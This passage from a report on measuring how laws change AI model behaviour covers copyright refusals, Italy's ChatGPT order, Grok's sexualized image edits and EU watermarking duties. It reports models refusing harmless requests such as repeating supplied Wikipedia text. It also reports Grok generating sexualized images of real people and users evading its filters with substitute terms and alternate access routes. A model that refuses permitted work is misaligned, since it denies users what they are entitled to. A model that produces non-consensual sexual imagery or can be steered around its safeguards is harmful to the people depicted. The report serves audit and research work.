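The problem extends beyond books. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat Wikipedia text, which Wikipedia publishes under an open license. The user had already supplied the text, so refusing to repeat it did not protect anyone's market.

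Lawful quotation from protected works is harder for a company to allow. European law permits quotation for purposes such as criticism, but the quoted passage must serve a point in a new text. A matching filter detects only matching words, so it would treat a student who quotes three sentences of a novel to analyze them the same as someone who wants to read them without paying. A higher length threshold would help the student but also let more unlawful copies through.

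Companies have little legal incentive to correct such errors, because a publisher can sue over a copied chapter, while a student who is refused needlessly will probably just look for the book elsewhere. China's technical standard limits unnecessary refusals to 5%, but copyright law has no equivalent limit.

Copyright restrictions could also make a model refuse requests that have nothing to do with copying. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to test for this by strengthening a pattern of internal activity associated with copyright refusals and scoring whether the model starts refusing harmless questions. Running this test on versions of a model from before and after a lawsuit could show whether the developer had trained a narrow restriction or a broader reluctance to answer.

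### A test with matched texts

A convincing study would compare protected and public-domain texts of the same type and length that the model has memorized equally well. Researchers could estimate memorization from how much of each text an older version of the model reproduces. They should match the texts on one set of answers and measure the starting level of reproduction on a new set, because choosing prompts by a model's own answers produces a false drop.

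The protected texts should include works whose owners sued, works under license and works whose owners did neither. These groups help to separate the possible causes:

| Equally memorized texts | If the lawsuit caused the change | If a license caused it | If a general effort against memorization caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sued | Copying falls after the suit | No change at the license date | Copying falls with new models |
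| Owner licensed the text | Little change at the date of the suit | Change when the license begins | Copying falls with new models |
| Protected, no suit or license | Smaller fall, if the company fears more suits | No change | Copying falls with new models |
| Public domain | No change | No change | Copying falls with new models |

Researchers would fix the dates in advance and query both old and new model versions every week. They would record long matches, refusals, interrupted answers, summaries and invented passages separately. They would also request short quotations for a book review to measure how much lawful use the company blocked.

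Copyright expiry allows a simpler test that needs no lawsuit. On January 1, 2027, U.S. copyright will end for books published in 1931, including Pearl S. Buck's *The Good Earth*. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, published in 1932, will stay protected for another year. If a company's safeguards follow the law closely, its model should start to quote *The Good Earth* at length but not *Brave New World*. If nothing changes, that would suggest the company relies on an old list or on a general impression of which books are protected.

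Copyright terms also differ between countries, so researchers could use a single text to test whether a model's outputs depend on the user's location. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is in the public domain in Britain but not in the United States, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers could request the same chapter from London and New York, using accounts registered in each country. If the model quoted the chapter only in London, the difference would reflect local copyright law, because the text and the model's memory of it would be the same in both places.

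## Before-and-after tests around dated orders and labelling duties

A regulator's order against one product should be easier to study than a law that binds a whole industry. The order has a date, names the product and usually lists what the company must change. Rival products can serve as a comparison group, and if the regulator lifts the order, researchers can check whether the old behavior returns. A duty to label AI-generated content binds many companies at once, but it also has a start date and a required result that is easy to describe in advance.

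A scandal usually comes before an order, so a restriction introduced the same week as the order could be a response to bad publicity or to the managers' own regret. Publicity also changes what users ask for, attracting some people to the forbidden request and putting others off. Regulators tend to act when a problem is at its worst, so it might have eased without them.

Comparing countries helps to separate these causes. Embarrassing news about a chatbot reaches Italy and Spain on the same day, but an Italian order has legal force only in Italy. A change confined to Italy would therefore be good evidence that the order caused it.

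### Italy's order against ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. In April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions, which covered transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training on it. OpenAI described its compliance measures in a letter on April 25, according to the law firm Freshfields. In a statement three days later, carried in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the authority explained why it had lifted the order.

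OpenAI published a notice about its use of personal data, addressed to people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists other changes:

- a "welcome back" page in Italy with links to the notice and a new privacy policy
- a form that lets European users keep their chats out of the training data
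- a way for people to have information about them erased if they consider it inaccurate

Returning users in Italy also had to declare that they were adults or had a parent's permission. The Garante still wanted a proper age verification system.

Most of these changes affected documents and the interface. Only the erasure procedure could directly change an answer. For example, if ChatGPT falsely described someone in Turin as a convicted fraudster, that person could now ask OpenAI to remove the claim. A researcher could test this by asking ChatGPT about people who had requested erasure and equally obscure people who had not. The first group would have to volunteer, and many would probably prefer not to draw attention to the false claims.

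The main studies of the ban measured what people did without ChatGPT, not how it answered. The *ShareChat* archive of public conversations can't be used to compare ChatGPT's answers before and after the ban either, because its ChatGPT conversations begin in May 2023, just after the service returned.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of over 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose at the same time. Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive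 on routine tasks.

*Beyond Code* found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. It explains that this estimate may be too low because people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still count as banned. If a quarter of the Italian users did so and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would be 8.7 / 0.75, or about 11.6%.

The order changed who could ask the model questions, and that was enough to affect people's work even if every answer stayed the same. None of these figures measures an effect on the model itself. A programmer in Rome who used a VPN during the ban could have received the same answers as a programmer in Lisbon.

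### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X can tag the @Grok account in a public conversation, and it will reply. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, many users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images of real people within weeks, including some of children.

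| Date in 2026 | Regulators | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | The UK's data protection authority says it has contacted both companies | |
| January 9 | | Only paying subscribers can generate and edit images |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opens an investigation | |
| January 14–15 | | Worldwide: @Grok stops editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. Only where illegal: users can't generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear |
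| Early 2026 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X | |

The UK dates come from Taylor Wessing (2026) and the January 9 restriction from Fortune (2026). The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* distinguishes the worldwide restriction from the local one, which applied in the UK and elsewhere.

The British regulators had opened inquiries but had not ordered a change when X announced the mid-January restrictions. Several governments had also threatened to suspend Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Any effect the law had by that date therefore came from expected enforcement. The worldwide restriction could equally have been a response to public anger, which was also worldwide.

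The local restriction is much better for testing the effect of law, because X said it would apply only where the images were illegal. A researcher could have sent the same requests from Britain and from a country where the images were legal, before and after January 14. If refusals had risen only in Britain, worldwide anger or the company's regret would not easily have explained the difference. The test would have needed a part of Grok that the worldwide restriction did not cover, since @Grok was supposed to refuse everywhere.

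Journalists retested Grok within days, and the results depended on how they accessed it. In Britain, some requests produced the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." But TechSpot cites a test by The Verge in which free accounts could still undress women in images through X's apps and websites. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, confirmed that free users could still open the editing tool through an "Edit image" button, despite the subscriber restriction. LBC reports that Reuters journalists also obtained sexualized images after X's announcements.

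The most useful retest compared Britain and the United States. In both countries, WIRED's reporters used free accounts on Grok's own website to remove the clothing from two images of men (*Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*). A researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics told WIRED that Grok's website could generate nudity that Grok on X could not. This suggests that at least part of the restriction was a filter on X rather than a change to the model's weights, though the two services may have run different models.

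These tests show that the restrictions had gaps, but not how many requests the restrictions stopped. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts at random, a journalist who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one image through, and could truthfully report that the tool still works.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides a proper count, but only for the period after the restrictions. From February 19 to March 27, 2026, the researchers repeatedly sampled @Grok's latest replies and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could analyze 50,041.

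An AI model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations. A human annotator then confirmed 1,526 in which a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had produced one. That is 3.05% of the conversations analyzed, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users said they were the person in the picture. The images from another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, possibly because X had removed the worst ones. Even if all the missing images were sexualized, the share would be below 6%.

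X had said its worldwide restriction would stop the @Grok account from making such edits, but cases continued throughout the five weeks, so the restriction was not fully effective. It is unclear whether it reduced the edits, because nobody has published a sample from early January collected the same way. The earlier estimate of "millions" can't be directly compared with the 3% figure because it counts images rather than measuring a share of conversations, and the two studies may define a sexualized image differently.

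The 3% figure also leaves out requests that Grok refused without generating an image, so it doesn't measure how often Grok complied. A model that refused most sexualizing requests could produce the same figure as one that refused almost none. The figure also depends heavily on nine accounts, which were behind 20.3% of the confirmed cases. If they had left X, it would have fallen to about 2.4% with no change to Grok.

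X's announcement named bikinis, and only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while sexualized outfits in general, such as bunny suits, appeared in 54.1%. A filter that caught the word "bikini" but not its substitutes would produce this pattern, and Fontana and colleagues cite an audit that found users evading Grok's safeguards with substitute terms. But users may have preferred costumes, and only a sample from before the restriction could show which explanation is right.

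A new EU rule allows a better test. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make, without explicit consent, realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in sexually explicit activities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Researchers could repeat the February sampling and compare the results. If the ban changed Grok, images with nudity should fall by more than images that change a person's costume without exposing intimate parts, because the ban's wording does not clearly cover the second kind. Researchers would also need a sample from just before December, because Grok may have changed for other reasons since March.

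### Labels and hidden marks

Labelling duties apply to many systems, so researchers can count how many comply. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden marks in files. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark all output in a form that software can detect, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly.

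Both EU duties have applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted that July gave systems already on the market until December 2, but only for the machine-readable marks. A voluntary code of practice gives the details (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026). Under the code, most content should carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself.

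A visible label is the easiest outcome in this field to measure, though it leaves the answer itself unchanged. One image is often enough to show whether a system adds a label by default, and two people will nearly always agree on whether it is there. Researchers don't have to decide what a full answer would have contained, translate a prompt or obtain a secret key. They should still record the account type, because some companies remove the label for paying customers.

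Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators before the EU duties applied. They requested at least two images from each, including one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the files, ran the available detection tools and read each system's documentation.

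Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) used machine-readable marks, though five of these marked only some of their images. Nine systems could add a visible mark, but users of five could remove it, for instance by paying. Only four systems (8%) met the researchers' standard for a deepfake label. Machine-readable marks were much more common in systems from companies that ran their own models (8 of 10) than in the other systems (11 of 40).

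The same team tested ten well-known tools on September 21, 2026, seven weeks after the duties began, and found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). This second sample contains mostly large companies, which usually marked their images already, so the result should not be described as a rise from 38% to 88%. The two unmarked files both came from one tool, Luma, so nine of the ten tools used machine-readable marks, compared with eight of ten in the most similar group a year earlier.

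Five companies' tools appear in both studies, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Tool | Marks in the 2025 study | Marks in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed metadata | Signed metadata, invisible watermark |
| Runway | Signed metadata | Signed metadata, invisible watermark |
| Google Gemini | Ordinary metadata, invisible watermark | Signed metadata, invisible watermark, visible mark |
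| xAI's Grok | Ordinary metadata | Signed metadata |
| Adobe | Signed metadata, visible mark | Signed metadata |

None of the five combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark in 2025, but three did by September 2026. A simple count would miss this change because all five already marked their images in 2025. The EU's code asks for this combination, so the change matches the content of the rule as well as its general aim. Some of the change may come from better detection, because the second study used newer tools. The measurements are also more than a year apart, so they can't show whether the companies acted because of the August deadline.

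The smaller systems would be a more informative test because 29 of the 40 that did not run their own models had no detectable mark in 2025, so they had the most to change. Repeating the 50-system study after December 2 would show how many have since added one.

These audits do not test compliance in China. Three of the ten tools, CapCut, HappyHorse and Kling AI, belong to Chinese companies, and all three added both a visible watermark and metadata, as China's rule requires. But Gemini also added both, and a visible logo can also advertise the tool, so the watermarks may not be a response to the rule. Testing the rule's effect would require comparing files from the same mainland services before and after September 2025.

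Marks on a file do not guarantee that viewers see a label. In an audit published in March 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, uploaded content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's generators to social media. Instagram labelled only 14% of it. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded five files from those three companies to Instagram, which labelled all five. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but Article 50's marking duty applies to generators, not platforms. Meta may have improved its detection for other reasons, including the EU's separate law on large platforms.

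### A watermark in the words themselves

An image watermark can be hidden in pixels, but a text watermark has to affect the model's choice of words. When several words would fit, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it. Watermarking is therefore the only labelling measure that changes the answer itself, though its effect on quality seems to be tiny. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested a published method on two downloadable models. In ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new random seed. In code, it reduced correctness by three percentage points in one model and by too little to measure in the other.

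Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and says it introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says the watermark applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. Comparing Claude's answers in Paris and New York would therefore show no effect of the law. Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, well before the labelling duty applied, so not every watermark is a response to that duty. OpenAI would be a better test because it built a text watermark and decided in 2024 not to release it.

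It is hard for outsiders to check any of this without the key, and editing makes it harder. In Delbianco and colleagues' model, an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens (words or parts of words) at random, and the watermark depends on each token and the h tokens before it. The share of the signal that survives is:

(1 − δ)^(h + 1)

With h at 4, a common setting, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the signal. The length of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the remaining signal, so the passage would have to be almost three times as long.

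Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for the watermark without a key. He also retested two models, which gave a rare before-and-after measurement of a change that a company attributes to an AI law. He asked Claude models to write out a 40-digit number within a sentence and then choose one of four fruits. The number had nine versions that differed only in the last digit. A watermark based on the preceding tokens should make the choice of fruit depend on that digit in the same way across different sentences. For each digit, he calculated how often on average the model chose its favorite fruit, adjusting for differences between sentences. He then measured the dependence as the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

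In September 2026, Anthropic listed neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor Claude Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. By November 8, it listed both, and Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again. Sonnet 5's gap rose from 0.12 to 0.47. Its preferences across the nine digits also closely followed those of Claude Fable 5.1, which already carried the watermark, as expected if the models share a key. Haiku 4.5's gap rose only from 0.07 to 0.13, and the main test found no sign of a watermark.

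The change came between the law's August start date and its December deadline for older systems, so the timing fits. But the main test for Sonnet 5, which Desyatirikov had chosen in advance, gave a p-value of 0.016, which was inconclusive under his rules. An unwatermarked open model produced a gap of 0.59 on the same task, so a large gap alone proves little. The change in Sonnet 5 is more convincing because the model's name and the prompts stayed the same.

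Haiku 4.5's result remains unexplained. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark may be unreliable when users change settings such as temperature, but Desyatirikov used the default settings. He also had no unwatermarked Claude model to retest in November, so he could not rule out an unrelated update to Sonnet 5. Anthropic now offers its detector privately to regulators, independent researchers and some others, who could use it to check both models directly.

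### How the three cases compare

On the graded scale of evidence, the most famous order provides the least evidence about a model's answers.

| Case | Outcome | Grade | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | ChatGPT's availability in Italy | 4 | None; access ended with the order and returned when the Garante lifted it |
| Italy's order | ChatGPT's answers | None | A measurement of the answers |
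| Grok restrictions | Sexualized images of real people | 1 at most | A sample from before January 14, collected the same way |
| EU marking duty | Hidden marks in images | 2 | Measurements close to the start date |
| EU marking duty | Watermark in Claude's text | 3 for Sonnet 5, tentatively | A model without the watermark for comparison, and an explanation for Haiku 4.5 |

This ranking depends largely on how much warning each rule gave. The Italian order and the pressure on Grok arrived suddenly, so the companies had little time to comply early, but nobody had collected a suitable set of answers or images beforehand. The EU adopted its marking duty two years before it applied, which gave researchers time to measure 50 systems in advance but also gave companies time to comply early.
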